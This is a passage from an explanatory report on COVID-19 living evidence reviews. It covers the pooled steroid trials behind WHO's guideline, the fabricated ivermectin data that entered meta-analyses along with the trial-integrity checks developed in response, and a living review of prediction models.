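| All trials, random-effects | 7 | 1,703 | 0.70 | 0.48 to 1.01 |
| Without RECOVERY | 6 | about 700 | 0.77 | 0.56 to 1.07 |
| Dexamethasone only | 3 | 1,282 | 0.64 | 0.50 to 0.82 |
| Hydrocortisone only | 3 | 374 | 0.69 | 0.43 to 1.12 |
| Methylprednisolone only | 1 | 47 | 0.91 | 0.29 to 2.87 |

The odds ratio of 0.66 corresponds to a risk ratio of 0.80, which means that steroids reduced the risk of death by a fifth, not a third. The press statement from the team's statisticians, NIHR Bristol Biomedical Research Centre's *Analysis of seven trials finds that corticosteroids reduce risk of death* (2020), correctly used the figure of a fifth.

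RECOVERY supplied 59% of the patients. Its share of the statistical weight can be worked out from the intervals in the table. A 95% interval for a log odds ratio is 3.92 standard errors wide, so under the inverse-variance method

weight = (3.92 ÷ (ln upper limit − ln lower limit))²

This gives a total weight of 80.7 for all seven trials and 36.6 for the six without RECOVERY. The difference, 44.1, is RECOVERY's weight, about 55% of the total. The same arithmetic gives an odds ratio of about 0.58 for RECOVERY, a larger benefit than the pooled result of the other six trials.

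*Could Exogenous Insulin Ameliorate the Metabolic Dysfunction Induced by Glucocorticoids and COVID-19?* reports that without RECOVERY, the results of the six smaller trials also favoured steroids but were compatible with no effect. This was partly because several hydrocortisone trials had stopped early, after RECOVERY's results led their investigators to think it unethical to keep withholding steroids. Pooling made use of trials that could no longer answer the question alone. The evidence of a benefit still depended heavily on RECOVERY. A later meta-analysis, *Efficacy of COVID-19 Treatments in Intensive Care Unit*, excluded RECOVERY because that trial reported critically ill patients only as a subgroup, and found no survival advantage from steroids.

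The random-effects interval just includes 1, so a team that chose its method after seeing the results could have reported either a clear benefit or an uncertain one. The protocol had already specified the fixed-effect analysis, which assumes a single true effect, as the main one. This was reasonable because the trials' results were similar (I² was 15.6%), and the random-effects method REACT used tends to give wide intervals when there are few trials. The benefit was probably real, but its size was less certain than the main analysis suggests.

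RECOVERY had tested only dexamethasone. The smaller trials added an estimate for hydrocortisone, which was similar but much less precise. The pooled data on harms were weaker. Only six trials recorded serious adverse events, and each used its own definition. In those trials, 64 of 354 patients on steroids had a serious adverse event, compared with 80 of 342 in the comparison groups.

### From the pooled result to a recommendation

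WHO started work on its guideline when RECOVERY's preliminary report came out on 22 June 2020. WHO's *Corticosteroids for COVID-19* (2020) describes a voting panel of 21 clinicians, methodologists and other scientists, and two COVID-19 survivors. None declared a conflict of interest. Before the discussion, they agreed that a simple majority would decide the direction of each recommendation and that a strong recommendation would need 80% of the vote. A strong recommendation means that all or almost all fully informed patients would choose the treatment, while a conditional one means that most would, but many might want to talk it over with their doctor.

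For severe and critical illness, the members disagreed only about how strongly to recommend steroids. Nineteen of the 23 (83%) voted for a strong recommendation and four for a conditional one. One fewer vote would have made it 78%, too low for a strong recommendation. The four pointed out that doctors had kept many potentially eligible patients out of RECOVERY, and that nobody had detailed information about those patients. They also thought the trials had reported too little about harms. Between its two meetings, the panel added evidence from steroid trials in sepsis, pneumonia and acute lung failure. This evidence was mostly reassuring. The main likely harm was high blood sugar, with about 46 extra cases per 1,000 patients.

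The panel estimated that steroids would prevent 87 deaths per 1,000 critically ill patients and 67 per 1,000 patients with severe illness. For patients with non-severe illness, it estimated 39 more deaths per 1,000 (interval from 12 fewer to 107 more) and conditionally advised against steroids. REACT had studied only the critically ill, so the other two estimates came from RECOVERY alone.

The panel met to review the evidence on 17 July, only 11 days after the last follow-up in the pooled trials. Lamontagne, Agoritsas and colleagues date the steroid recommendations to the same day in *A living WHO guideline on drugs for the treatment and prevention of covid-19*. WHO published them 47 days later, so almost two-thirds of the 72 days between RECOVERY's report and publication came after the panel had seen the data. Some of that time went on peer review and coordinating publication with the journals.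 Doctors could already read RECOVERY's report, but they had to wait until September for the pooled results. Even so, the 58 days from last follow-up to publication compare well with the median of 152 days Cochrane's living reviews took from search to publication.

### How the *BMJ* review kept the guideline supplied

REACT's steroid analysis addressed only one question. For continuing evidence on other drugs, the panel relied mainly on *Drug treatments for covid-19*, a living network meta-analysis by Siemieniuk, Bartoszko and colleagues, first published in the *BMJ* in July 2020. MAGIC, a non-profit foundation that helps organisations produce guidelines, coordinated the meta-analysis and gave the panel technical support.

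The review team searched every weekday until 2023, then weekly. A machine learning filter picked out probable randomised trials, and pairs of reviewers screened them and extracted the data. The panel told the reviewers which outcomes it needed. In the later review of mild and moderate illness, Ibrahim and colleagues stopped collecting several outcomes, including how quickly patients cleared the virus, because the panel did not consider them critical to its decisions. They had also stopped searching six Chinese databases, whose results had not meaningfully changed the evidence for any drug.

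Ibrahim, Oliveros and colleagues (2023) report in *Lessons learnt from conducting a living systematic review and network meta-analysis* that staff turnover was a problem here too. The team split the work among four subteams with their own leaders and put results on a website to get around publication delays. The website mattered because the November 2023 version of the guideline used updated results that were still in peer review. The journal article appeared only in May 2025, so waiting for it would have delayed the recommendations by 18 months.

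The reviewers and the panel were not fully separate, because François Lamontagne, who led the panel's methodologists, is also an author of the *BMJ* review. The *BMJ* and REACT teams each rated the certainty of the steroid evidence as moderate, for different reasons, and the panel relied on a third assessment by its own methodologists. People who know both the data and the panel can work quickly, but the overlap makes the three ratings a weaker check on each other than ratings from separate teams.

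### How new evidence changed the advice

A standing WHO committee decides when there is enough new evidence to revise a recommendation. WHO's *Therapeutics and COVID-19* (2021) explains that the publication of SOLIDARITY, a large WHO trial of several drugs, prompted one such update, with strong recommendations against hydroxychloroquine and lopinavir-ritonavir.

Not every new trial requires a new version. Metcovid, a steroid trial, was registered after REACT's search and published on 12 August 2020, after the panel had reached its decision. REACT added it in a supplement, where it made the results more consistent but otherwise changed little. The panel considered it and left the recommendation unchanged. Lamontagne and colleagues recorded this in a short table of dates, triggers and actions, information that readers of most Cochrane living reviews lacked.

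The clearest reversal concerned remdesivir, an antiviral. In September 2020 WHO noted that it might speed up recovery. On 20 November the guideline's second version conditionally advised against it for all hospital patients. The *BMJ* review's conclusion also changed. SPS's *Drug treatments for covid-19*, a commentary for the British health service, describes an update with 50 more trials, which found that remdesivir may not reduce deaths or shorten symptoms. Later trials and a finer division of patients changed the advice again. In April 2022 the panel conditionally recommended remdesivir for people with non-severe illness at high risk of going to hospital, and in September 2022 for severe but not critical illness. *Therapeutics for COVID-19*, by Agarwal, Agoritsas and colleagues, lists both recommendations as current in the fourteenth version, of November 2023.

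Advice can also go out of date when no new trial has appeared, and even a perfect literature search would miss this. The WHO panel at first assumed that patients would care about a drug only if it lowered their risk of hospital admission by six percentage points. By November 2023 the panel put that risk at about 3% for people over 65 and those with conditions such as diabetes, so no drug could have met the threshold for them. *A living WHO guideline on drugs for covid-19* (Agarwal, Hunt and colleagues, 2020) explains that the panel lowered the threshold to 1.5 points because admissions had become rarer and the drugs were easier to get and better understood. The panel then recommended Paxlovid for this group.

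*Glucocorticoid Treatment in Community-Acquired Pneumonia* reports that WHO's latest update still includes the strong recommendation for steroids. The advice against steroids in non-severe illness looks less secure. The panel had rated the evidence for it as low certainty, and Ibrahim and colleagues have since found that steroids probably shorten symptoms in mild and moderate illness and may reduce hospital admissions.

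WHO issued 13 versions of the guideline by January 2023, on average one every ten weeks, and then slowed down. The August 2025 version, *Therapeutics and COVID-19* (2025), came 21 months after the previous one. Its web page lists the earlier versions by date and marks them as outdated, so readers can at least tell which advice is current and how old it is.

### Why the fast answer was reliable

REACT depended on trial teams sharing unpublished results, which researchers are often reluctant to do. These teams gave up little by sharing, because the lead investigators of all seven trials were part of the review team, and three of the teams published their own papers in *JAMA* on the same day as the meta-analysis. Using death as the outcome also helped, because deaths are easy to count and leave little room for interpretation. Even so, one trial counted deaths at 21 days and another at 30. WHO's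 panel was also ready to use the results, with its members, voting rules and methodologists in place, whereas Cochrane's authors often had to wait in an editorial queue after finishing an update.

The trials were also good. REACT rated the death results of six as low risk of bias and those of the seventh as "some concerns" because of how it had assigned patients to groups. RECOVERY's results were already fairly clear, and the panel was willing to make a strong recommendation for severe illness based on that trial alone. Without REACT, the panel would probably still have recommended steroids for the critically ill, but with less confidence and less basis for including hydrocortisone. Quickly pooling small, weak trials would have given a much less useful answer, as PAHO found for most of the treatments it reviewed.

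REACT also didn't have to deal with dishonest data. Its protocol called for totals rather than individual patient data, so the analysts relied on each team's own count of deaths and survivors. If one of the seven teams had invented its patients, the analysts would have pooled the invented deaths with the real ones, unless something on the form about the trial's conduct had looked wrong.

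## Ivermectin: false trial data inside meta-analyses

Reviewers who pooled trials of ivermectin, a cheap drug against parasites, didn't notice at first that some of the data were false. A trial with an implausibly large benefit appeared as a preprint in November 2020 and went into at least two major meta-analyses. A medical student and a few scientists outside the review teams exposed it eight months after the preprint appeared.

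### From preprint to meta-analysis

Governments were handing out ivermectin when there was almost no trial evidence. *COVID-19 and a Tale of Three Drugs* reports that as many as eight Latin American countries were including it in COVID-19 treatment kits by June 2020. The drug had shown a weak effect on the virus in the test tube, but only at doses far too large for people. Small trials then reported large falls in deaths. The most striking result came from Elgazzar and colleagues at Benha University in Egypt, who claimed a 90% reduction in mortality in a preprint on Research Square. In one of their comparisons, 2 patients died with ivermectin and 20 without it.

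By early January 2021 Andrew Hill, a pharmacologist at the University of Liverpool, was presenting a meta-analysis of ivermectin trials with a risk ratio for death of 0.17 (interval 0.08 to 0.35). A commentary in NEJM (2021) pointed out at the time that none of the trials had yet appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, and that trials with unfavorable results might be missing. In NEJM's *The Rise and Fall of Ivermectin* (2022), the journal editor Paul Sax recalls that Hill contacted the researchers behind the largest trial, a precaution most reviewers don't take, and that they repeatedly assured him their data were sound.

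Sax invited Hill to submit the work to *Open Forum Infectious Diseases*, which published it on 6 July 2021 after peer review. By then more trials had come in and the benefit had shrunk, but it was still large, at a 56% reduction in deaths according to Sax. A slide in *Developing a tool for detecting problematic RCTs in health systematic reviews*, by Jack Wilkinson, a statistician at the University of Manchester, gives a risk ratio of 0.49 (0.28 to 0.86) from 12 trials. A separate team, Bryant and colleagues, had pooled 15 trials and found a risk ratio of 0.38 (0.19 to 0.73). Their article drew more than 45,000 tweets, according to The Hospitalist's *Ivermectin–COVID-19 study retracted; authors blame file mix-up*.

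The Egyptian preprint accounted for more than 10% of the overall effect in at least two of the major meta-analyses. Guideline panels were cautious despite the pooled figures. The US National Institutes of Health recommended against ivermectin in January 2021, and in March WHO advised using it only in trials. Many doctors prescribed it anyway. US prescriptions rose from about 3,600 a week before the pandemic to more than 39,000 in early April 2021.

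### What the critics checked

IFLScience reports that Jack Lawrence, a medical student in London, came across the preprint through an assignment for his master's degree. He first noticed that whole paragraphs seemed to come from press releases and websites, with words swapped by thesaurus. NZ Skeptics' *Ivermectin study withdrawn* (2021) quotes his favourite example, in which "severe acute respiratory syndrome" had become "extreme intense respiratory syndrome". This gave him a reason to look at the data, although plagiarism doesn't prove that a trial is false. Astral Codex Ten's *Ivermectin* says the raw data file was protected by the password "1234".

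Some of the patient records in the file were duplicates. Hill, Mirchandani and colleagues (2022), in *Ivermectin for the prevention of COVID-19*, put the number at about 79. Two real patients may well share an age or a blood result, but they will almost never match on everything. A hypothetical trial of 400 patients contains 79,800 possible pairs. If each pair has a one-in-ten chance of agreeing on each of ten unrelated measurements, the chance that any pair matches on all ten is below one in 100,000.

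The file also recorded some deaths on dates before the trial started. A typing error could explain one such date, but it is a less likely explanation for several in a file that also contains copied patients.

Kyle Sheldrick, a doctor in Sydney, worked separately and found standard deviations in the paper's tables that he called "mathematically impossible", as the news service Medical Brief reports. A standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their mean, and there is a limit to how large it can be. If every value lies between a and b and the mean is m, then in all but very small samples the standard deviation cannot be much more than

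√((m − a) × (b − m))

For patients aged 20 to 80 with a mean age of 50, the standard deviation can be at most √(30 × 30) = 30, which occurs when half the patients are 20 and half are 80. A table that gave 35 would be wrong. Whole-number data allow a similar check on the mean. Twenty patients cannot average 5.33 days in hospital, because a total of 106 days gives 5.30 and 107 gives 5.35. Anyone can run these checks from a published table, without the raw data.

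One of the original criticisms was weaker than it looked. Lawrence reported that the file included patients below the stated minimum age of 18, but an editor's note added to his article, GRFTR News' *Why Was a Major Study on Ivermectin for COVID-19 Just Retracted?*, says that earlier drafts of the preprint correctly gave the range as 14 to 80. This is a good reason to judge a trial on all its anomalies together.

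Research Square withdrew the preprint in mid-July 2021, citing "ethical concerns". Retraction Watch (2021) dates the withdrawal to 14 July, eight days after Hill's meta-analysis appeared, and Hill's team dates it to 15 July. In August, the journal that published the meta-analysis said in an expression of concern that the withdrawn study contained fraudulent data and that the meta-analysis would be retracted.

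Hill's team published a new analysis, *Ivermectin for COVID-19*, in early 2022, with the trials sorted by quality. The risk ratio for death was 0.08 (0.02 to 0.35) in the suspect Egyptian trial and 0.96 (0.56 to 1.66) in the trials at low risk of bias. If the Egyptian trial carried a little over 10% of the weight, removing it would raise a pooled ratio of 0.49 to only about 0.6. The rest of the apparent benefit came from other weak trials.

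Some of the ivermectin studies were very weak. In one trial, the groups differed at the start in a way that suggested randomisation had failed, and the authors did not answer requests for data. A Lebanese team retracted its paper after admitting that its data were garbled. An observational study reported a 100% benefit for prevention, but a hospital listed as one of its sites denied taking part. Lurie, in *Beyond the Curve*, counts ten retracted ivermectin studies.

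### How one false trial moves a pooled result

Suppose three honest trials of a useless drug each find a risk ratio of 1.0, with a standard error of 0.4 on the log scale. Under the inverse-variance method each has a weight of 1 ÷ 0.4² = 6.25. A fourth team invents a trial with a risk ratio of 0.1 and a standard error of 0.45, which gives it a weight of 4.94, or 21% of the total. The log of 0.1 is −2.30, so the pooled log ratio is

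(3 × 6.25 × 0 + 4.94 × −2.30) ÷ (18.75 + 4.94) = −0.48

which is a risk ratio of 0.62. The useless drug now seems to prevent more than a third of deaths, and the confidence interval excludes 1.

| Trials pooled | Method | Risk ratio | 95% interval | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three honest | Fixed-effect | 1.00 | 0.64 to 1.57 | 0% |
| Three honest, one invented at 0.1 | Fixed-effect | 0.62 | 0.41 to 0.93 | 86% |
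| Three honest, one invented at 0.1 | Random-effects | 0.57 | 0.20 to 1.65 | 86% |
| Three honest, four invented at 0.5 | Fixed-effect | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.96 | 0% |

The random-effects interval is much wider and includes 1 again. But the invented trial's share of the weight rises from 21% to 24%, and the central estimate moves further from the true value.

An I² of 86% is itself a warning. A reviewer who looked for its cause would quickly find that a single trial was responsible, and that without it the drug had no effect. The reviewer would then know which trial's data to ask for. The difference would not show that the trial was false, since a real trial can also differ because its patients were sicker or the dose was higher.

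Heterogeneity is a warning sign of fabricated trials only when they claim implausibly large effects. In the last row of the table, four invented trials each claim a believable halving of deaths, with the same standard error of 0.45 as before. They move the pooled result to 0.70, with an interval that excludes 1. I² is zero, so a reviewer checking only for heterogeneity would find nothing wrong.

### Why risk-of-bias ratings missed it

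The risk-of-bias tool doesn't cover whether the data are real, so someone who invents a trial can get a good rating by describing sound methods, such as perfectly concealing the next patient's assignment from the doctors enrolling patients. Vague reporting can also improve a bad trial's rating. Weibel, Popp and colleagues note in *Identifying and managing problematic trials* that reviewers who can't tell what happened often choose "unclear" or "some concerns" when the truth would have led to a worse rating.

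Review teams have to add checks to the standard tool, as Hill's group did in its revised work on prevention. The group compared patients' characteristics across treatment arms, checked that the arms had recruited on similar dates and in balanced numbers at each centre, and searched for duplicates in whatever patient-level files it could get.

Choosing which trials to include mattered more than any later statistical step. OrthoEvidence's *Meta-analyses Are Only As Good As The Studies They Combine* compares two reviews from about the same time. One pooled 15 trials and found a benefit, while the other included only two and found no clear effect. A website that pooled 29 studies found a risk ratio of 0.33 with a narrow interval. *Exploring some questions about meta-analysis (using ivermectin as an example)* (2022), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, argues that little can be done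 with studies with huge, unknown biases, and that the first step is to throw them out.

### Cochrane's research integrity assessment

Cochrane's ivermectin review, from the German CEOsys network, first appeared in July 2021. Its strict entry criteria excluded most of the trials that were later retracted. The authors were still uneasy about the trials that had qualified, so before updating the review they wrote a research integrity assessment with six criteria. Two reviewers independently apply the criteria in a fixed order before anyone rates risk of bias. The authors assessed 25 trials: 14 from the first version, three previously on hold, and eight new ones.

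| Criterion | What reviewers look for | Trials excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Retraction | A retraction notice or expression of concern | 1 |
| Registration | An entry in a public registry before the first patient enrolled | 9 |
| Ethics approval | A named committee, an approval number and written consent | 0 |
| Authors | Affiliations that fit the trial's location, and enough people to have run it | 0 |
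| Methods | A clear and plausible account of randomisation | 1 |
| Results | Believable recruitment, drop-out, patient characteristics and effects | 0 |

Reviewers exclude a trial that clearly fails any of the first three criteria. The other three call for more judgement, so reviewers write to the trial's authors and put the trial on hold until they reply. Three trials ended up on hold, which left 11.

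The registration criterion accounted for nearly all the exclusions, but it doesn't test for invented data. Weibel and colleagues defend it as a proxy, because registries are supposed to get third-party confirmation that a trial exists and because careful investigators tend to register. They concede that there is no evidence that admitting only registered trials keeps out untrustworthy ones. The rule surely excluded some honest trials with poor paperwork, and it would be unworkable for a drug whose main trials were done before registries existed. The zero in the last row doesn't show that the results check is useless, because the first two criteria had already excluded ten trials before they could reach it.

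The June 2022 update dropped seven of the original 14 trials. The 11 trials that passed the integrity check covered 3,409 people, and none tested ivermectin for prevention. For deaths, the risk ratio was 0.60 (0.14 to 2.51) in moderate to severe illness and 0.77 (0.47 to 1.25) in mild illness. These results don't rule out a benefit, but they aren't good evidence of one. In a news article, *Ivermectin for COVID-19 review update* (2022), the Liverpool School of Tropical Medicine said the review team had become more confident that ivermectin makes little or no difference. The integrity check therefore supported the conclusion the review had already reached using its ordinary entry criteria.

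### INSPECT-SR

The six criteria came from six people working on one review. Wilkinson led a larger project to find out which checks are worth doing on any trial. His team gathered 116 candidates from the literature and experts, set aside those that need individual patient data, and tested 72 of the rest on published Cochrane reviews. *Assessing the feasibility and impact of clinical trial trustworthiness checks*, by Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues, reports the results for 95 trials from 50 reviews. Assessors had some concerns about the authenticity of 24 trials and serious concerns about six, 32% in all. Only two of those trials carried a retraction or an expression of concern.

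These ratings were almost unrelated to risk of bias. The one clear association was with how well the researchers had concealed the assignment of patients, and it was the reverse of the expected one. Assessors worried more often about trials rated at low or unclear risk on this measure than about those rated at high risk. False trials with well-written methods sections could explain this, but the finding rests on small numbers.

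The 32% does not estimate how common fraud is. Assessors had little or no familiarity with the subject of nearly half the reviews, and some of the statistical checks gave false alarms. For example, a correct p-value can look wrong when recalculated from rounded figures. Removing every suspect trial would have left 11 of the 50 meta-analyses with no trials, but the project included only small meta-analyses, and more than half had just one trial. In the meta-analyses that still had trials, the removal did not change whether any result was statistically significant.

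Running the full list took more than three hours for 42% of the trials, which is too long for routine use. The team cut it down in a two-round survey, completed by 148 and then 134 people, and a series of meetings. Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues (2025), in *INSPECT-SR*, present the resulting tool, which has 21 checks in four groups:

- notices published after the paper, including those on the same team's other work
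- the trial's conduct, such as ethics approval, registration and whether it could have recruited so many patients in the time
- copied text and manipulated or duplicated figures
- the results themselves, with 11 checks, among them impossible means and variances, implausible effects and numbers that differ between text and tables

Reviewers weigh the answers without a points system and rate the trial as raising no concerns, some concerns or serious concerns. They exclude trials that raise serious concerns, and run the analysis with and without those that raise some concerns. A rating of serious concerns is not a finding of misconduct, because an honest but disastrous error can produce the same signs. In user testing, the assessment took a median of 45 minutes per trial, compared with about six hours for the risk-of-bias ratings in the community care review described earlier.

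INSPECT-SR would probably have flagged the Egyptian preprint, since the reworded press releases, the impossible standard deviations and the 90% fall in deaths were all visible in the paper itself. The copied patients and the early deaths were visible only in the raw file. Forgers could also use the checklist, perhaps with help from a language model, to write a fake trial that passes it. Wilkinson and colleagues expect the tool to deter more forgeries than it helps to improve, but nobody has tested this. Cochrane reports in *New tool detects problematic trials before they distort evidence* that the developers have submitted INSPECT-SR for formal endorsement, and it was training reviewers to use the tool in March 2026 (Cochrane, 2026).

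### Whether to require individual patient data

Lawrence, Sheldrick and three other critics made a more radical proposal in a letter to *Nature Medicine*, reprinted in Medical Brief's *Ivermectin papers show limitations of ‘inherently unreliable’ summary data*. They wanted anyone doing a meta-analysis of COVID-19 treatments to request and inspect the individual patient data from every trial, even if the analysis itself uses only summary data. They also wanted trial teams to upload anonymised data when they publish. If a team could not or would not share its data, reviewers should rate the trial at high risk of bias, leave it out, or both.

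They mainly argue that most of the flaws in the ivermectin trials would have been obvious in the raw data. Besides copied blocks of patient records, they mention terminal digit bias. The last digits of precise measurements should be spread fairly evenly from 0 to 9, but people who make up numbers tend to favour some digits.

Wilkinson's slides describe further tests for when the data are available. One is to plot each characteristic in the order in which patients joined the trial. If a clinic changed its equipment halfway through, the measurements should shift in both arms, because patients were assigned at random, so a shift in only one arm is suspicious. Another is to compare each patient with the next. How long one woman has been infertile should not predict the figure for the woman recruited after her, but made-up numbers typed in one after another are often correlated. Relationships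 between variables, such as the length of a pregnancy and the baby's weight, are also hard to fake without expert knowledge.

In March 2022 the same journal published a reply, *Meta-analyses based on summary data can provide timely, thorough and reliable evidence*. The steroid analysis supports its argument. REACT asked seven trial teams for totals and had a reliable answer within weeks. Waiting for patient records from all seven trials, with the privacy agreements these require, would have delayed the answer and probably not changed it.

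Investigating a trial properly also takes time, usually at least a day according to Wilkinson, and Weibel and colleagues say that few reviewers have the statistical training for it. The PAHO team could not have done this for its 924 randomised trials every four weeks.

A strict rule would also exclude many genuine trials. In the test on 95 trials, 81% failed or possibly failed the check for publicly available data. Some of those teams might have shared their data if asked, but reviewers would still have to discard data from many real patients along with the invented ones. Lawrence and his co-authors reply that teams can generally address privacy by planning for anonymised sharing when they apply for ethics approval, but that would help only with future trials. A determined forger could also satisfy the rule by supplying a forged data file.

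The critics are right that summary data can't rule out fabrication, but reviewers don't necessarily need every patient record from every trial. Journals that call on Wilkinson already start with the published paper and request patient data only if something looks wrong. A review team could do the same, and also request data for any trial whose removal would change the conclusion. In the worked example, that would mean one request instead of four. This added check would miss several forgeries that were each too small to change the conclusion alone, so a team might also need to check a random sample of the remaining trials.

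### The pooled estimates in 2026

Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *The role of ivermectin in the prevention and treatment of SARS-CoV-2 infection*, pooled 40 randomised trials with 23,243 participants, from a search in October 2025. The risk ratio for death was 0.94 (0.74 to 1.20) in hospital patients and 0.88 (0.55 to 1.42) in outpatients. These intervals are compatible with a modest benefit or harm, but not with a reduction in deaths close to the 83% that Hill first presented. Excluding the eight trials with a high risk of bias barely changed the estimate for deaths.

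Wang and colleagues rated risk of bias but report no integrity check. This probably made little difference to the treatment results, because large trials now carry much of the weight. It is a bigger concern for prevention, where the risk ratio for infection was 0.37 (0.12 to 1.20), an apparent 63% reduction that narrowly missed significance. That estimate comes from four trials with highly inconsistent results (I² of 96%), two of which Hill's team had rated as high risk. In one of those two, the investigators closed the control group halfway through but continued the ivermectin group, and they gave laboratory tests for the virus to only 12% of the control group and 2% of the ivermectin group.

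## The living review of COVID-19 prediction models

Researchers published hundreds of COVID-19 prediction models, which combine facts about a person, such as age, blood results or a lung scan, into a probability. A diagnostic model estimates the chance that someone has COVID-19, and a prognostic model estimates the chance that they will deteriorate or die. The models ranged from scores that a doctor could add up on paper to deep-learning systems that read scans. Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020) set out to judge all of them in a living review for the *BMJ*, *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*.

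The team, which called itself COVID-PRECISE, rated each model and posted the ratings in a public table on its website. It did not pool the results. Pooling would have made little sense, because the models predicted different things in different people, and even results for a single model varied widely. Five studies tested CURB-65, an older pneumonia score, on COVID-19 patients and reported its C index, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who had the outcome than to a random patient who did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Wynants and colleagues list the five results as 0.58, 0.74, 0.75, 0.84 and 0.88. The studies came from different countries and did not all predict the same outcome, and all but one were at high risk of bias, so a doctor would have learned little from their average.

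| Version | Literature searched to | Papers | Models | Risk of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24 March 2020 | 27 | 31 | All high or unclear |
| Update 1 | 7 April 2020 | 51 | 66 | All high or unclear |
| Update 2 | 5 May 2020 | 107 | 145 | All high |
| Update 3 | 1 July 2020 | 169 | 232 | 97% high, 3% unclear |
| Update 4 (final) | 17 February 2021 | 310 | 606 | 90% high, 5% unclear, 5% low |

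The counts are cumulative and include new tests of existing models. The last row excludes 125 diagnostic models because the team stopped reviewing them once laboratory tests were widely available.

### Keeping up with the papers

The first version came out on 7 April 2020, two weeks after its last search. Update 3 came out seven months after its last search and the final version 18 months after, so the final assessments, published in August 2022, covered only models from the first year of the pandemic. The team labelled that version as final, which few living reviews did. It had also stopped adding new preprints after 5 May 2020, so it assessed later preprints only once a journal had published them.

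By the end, the team had collected 126,978 titles, and 412 papers qualified, about one in 300. Most of the records came from a list of COVID-19 papers that an institute in Bern kept up to date. From the second update on, the team also used a classifier, trained on the records its members had already screened by hand, to remove records whose word patterns made them very unlikely to be relevant. Pairs of reviewers screened the rest.

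Overall accuracy is a poor measure of such a tool when so few papers are relevant. A classifier that rejected every paper would be right 99.7% of the time and find nothing. The team therefore prioritized sensitivity, the share of relevant papers that the classifier keeps. A reviewer can discard an irrelevant record in a minute, but nobody will notice a relevant one that the software has removed.

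The classifier did not speed up the ratings. The final update added 499 models and tests of models, and each needed two reviewers, which probably explains much of the delay.

### How PROBAST works

The reviewers used PROBAST, a risk-of-bias tool for prediction studies. According to *Predicting In-Hospital Mortality in Severe COVID-19*, a review that also used it, PROBAST has 20 questions in four domains:

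- participants: whether the patients resemble those the model is meant for
- predictors: whether doctors would have the information when they need the prediction
- outcome: whether the researchers defined and measured it properly
- analysis: whether there were enough patients, and whether the researchers handled missing data and tested the model correctly

Each of the four domains gets a rating of high, low or unclear. According to *Systematic review of risk prediction models for sepsis-associated brain dysfunction*, the overall rating is high if any domain is high, low if all four are low, and unclear otherwise.

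The rating applies to the study rather than the model. A high rating means the reported performance is probably overstated, though the model may still be useful.

### The recurring faults

Many teams used the wrong patients. Of the models based on medical images, 73% came from studies with an inappropriate or unclear design, often one that collected infected patients separately from controls who were healthy or had other illnesses. Wynants and colleagues list an early system with a C index of 0.996, which its developers had tested on cases from China and controls from the United States. Software could do well on such a test by learning to tell the scanners apart. Another team had no COVID-19 patients and trained three models on admissions for pneumonia, flu and other chest infections.

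Some studies of mortality left out everyone who was still in hospital when the study ended. Suppose a hospital admits 100 people, and when the study ends 10 have died, 30 have gone home and 60 are still there. Leaving out the 60 gives a death rate of 25%, but the true figure could be anything from 10% to 70%.

The models had problems with statistical analysis more often than with the choice of patients. In the review's final version, 87% of the models were at high risk of bias in the analysis domain, compared with 18% in the participants domain. A quarter of all the models were at low risk of bias in every domain except analysis, so those researchers had adequate data and could have avoided the problem.

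The most common fault was too small a sample, which affected 67% of models. The review used a threshold of at least ten outcome events, such as deaths, for each candidate predictor, including predictors that the researchers tried and discarded. The median new model was based on 414 patients and 74 events, enough for about seven candidate predictors. Small samples lead to overfitting, in which a model fits chance patterns in its own data, and 41% of the models did not properly account for this. Researchers had not validated 16% of the models at all, either internally, by reusing the original data, or externally, on an independent set of patients.

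Only 26% of the models came with a calibration plot, which compares predicted risks with what happened. Without one, a good C index can be misleading. Suppose a model gives 10 patients a 90% risk of death and another 90 patients an 80% risk, and only the first 10 die. Its C index is a perfect 1 because it ranked every patient who died above every survivor, but it predicted 81 deaths instead of 10.

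### A worked example of overfitting

Suppose a researcher has records of ten patients, five of whom died, and looks through 40 blood markers for one that predicts death. Each marker is either high or low, and none has anything to do with the disease, so every reading is a coin toss. The researcher can take either a high or a low reading as the sign of death. There are ten ways for a marker to be right about exactly nine patients and one way for it to be right about all ten, so the chance that a given marker is right about at least nine is

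2 × (10 + 1) ÷ 2¹⁰ = 22 ÷ 1,024 ≈ 2.15%

The chance that at least one of the 40 does this well is 1 − 0.9785⁴⁰, or about 58%. So more often than not, the researcher can report a marker that is at least 90% accurate, even though it will be right half the time on new patients.

A larger sample reduces the exaggeration. With 100 patients, half of whom died, the best of the 40 useless markers would typically predict 62 outcomes correctly, which overstates its accuracy by 12 percentage points instead of 40.

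Internal validation helps only if the researcher repeats the whole search each time without the patients held back for testing. If the researcher picks the marker using all ten patients and then checks it on each of them in turn, it will still give the correct result for nine. Wynants and colleagues found this kind of mistake in some studies and no validation in others. One model for predicting severe disease in children was built from data on 105 patients, only eight of them severe cases, and got a perfect score on the same 105 children.

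### How the models did on new patients

De Jong, Rousset and colleagues (2022), several of whom had also worked on the living review, reported a larger test in *Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19*. They obtained individual records for 46,914 hospital patients in 18 countries and ran eight models on them. The pooled C indices ranged from 0.67 to 0.80, all below the median of 0.83 reported for the mortality models in the final version of the review.

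The 4C Mortality Score, a British model, came first with 0.80. Its developers had reported 0.77, so its performance held up, as expected for a model based on 35,463 patients and 11,426 deaths. A Chinese model that used only age and a history of high blood pressure or heart disease came second, with 0.77. *COVID precise*, an account of the project by Maastricht University, the lead author's employer, adds that several models predicted the course of the disease less well than age alone.

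Calibration was poor. On average, 29% fewer patients died than the 4C score predicted, and in a new setting deaths could plausibly range from a fifth of the predicted number to more than twice that number. De Jong's team concluded that even the best models needed adjusting before doctors used them routinely.

The living review rated the 4C score's risk of bias "unclear", partly because its developers hadn't explained how they turned scores into the risks they used to check calibration. That concern was reasonable, given how the calibration turned out. But the rating kept the 4C score, the best performer in de Jong's test, off the review's final list of recommended models. The test can't show whether models rated at high risk of bias do worse than those rated at low risk, because none of the eight models came from a development study with a low rating.

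### The recommended models

Until the final version, the team recommended no model for use. In update 3 it picked out two as worth testing further, the 4C score and a diagnostic model by Jehi and colleagues. The final version named eight:

- four Qcovid models, which predict hospital admission and death in the general UK population, separately for men and women
- the PRIEST score, which predicts death or the need for organ support within 30 days in people arriving at an emergency department
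- the ISARIC4C Deterioration model and Carr's model, which predict whether hospital patients will get worse
- Xie's model, which predicts death in hospital patients

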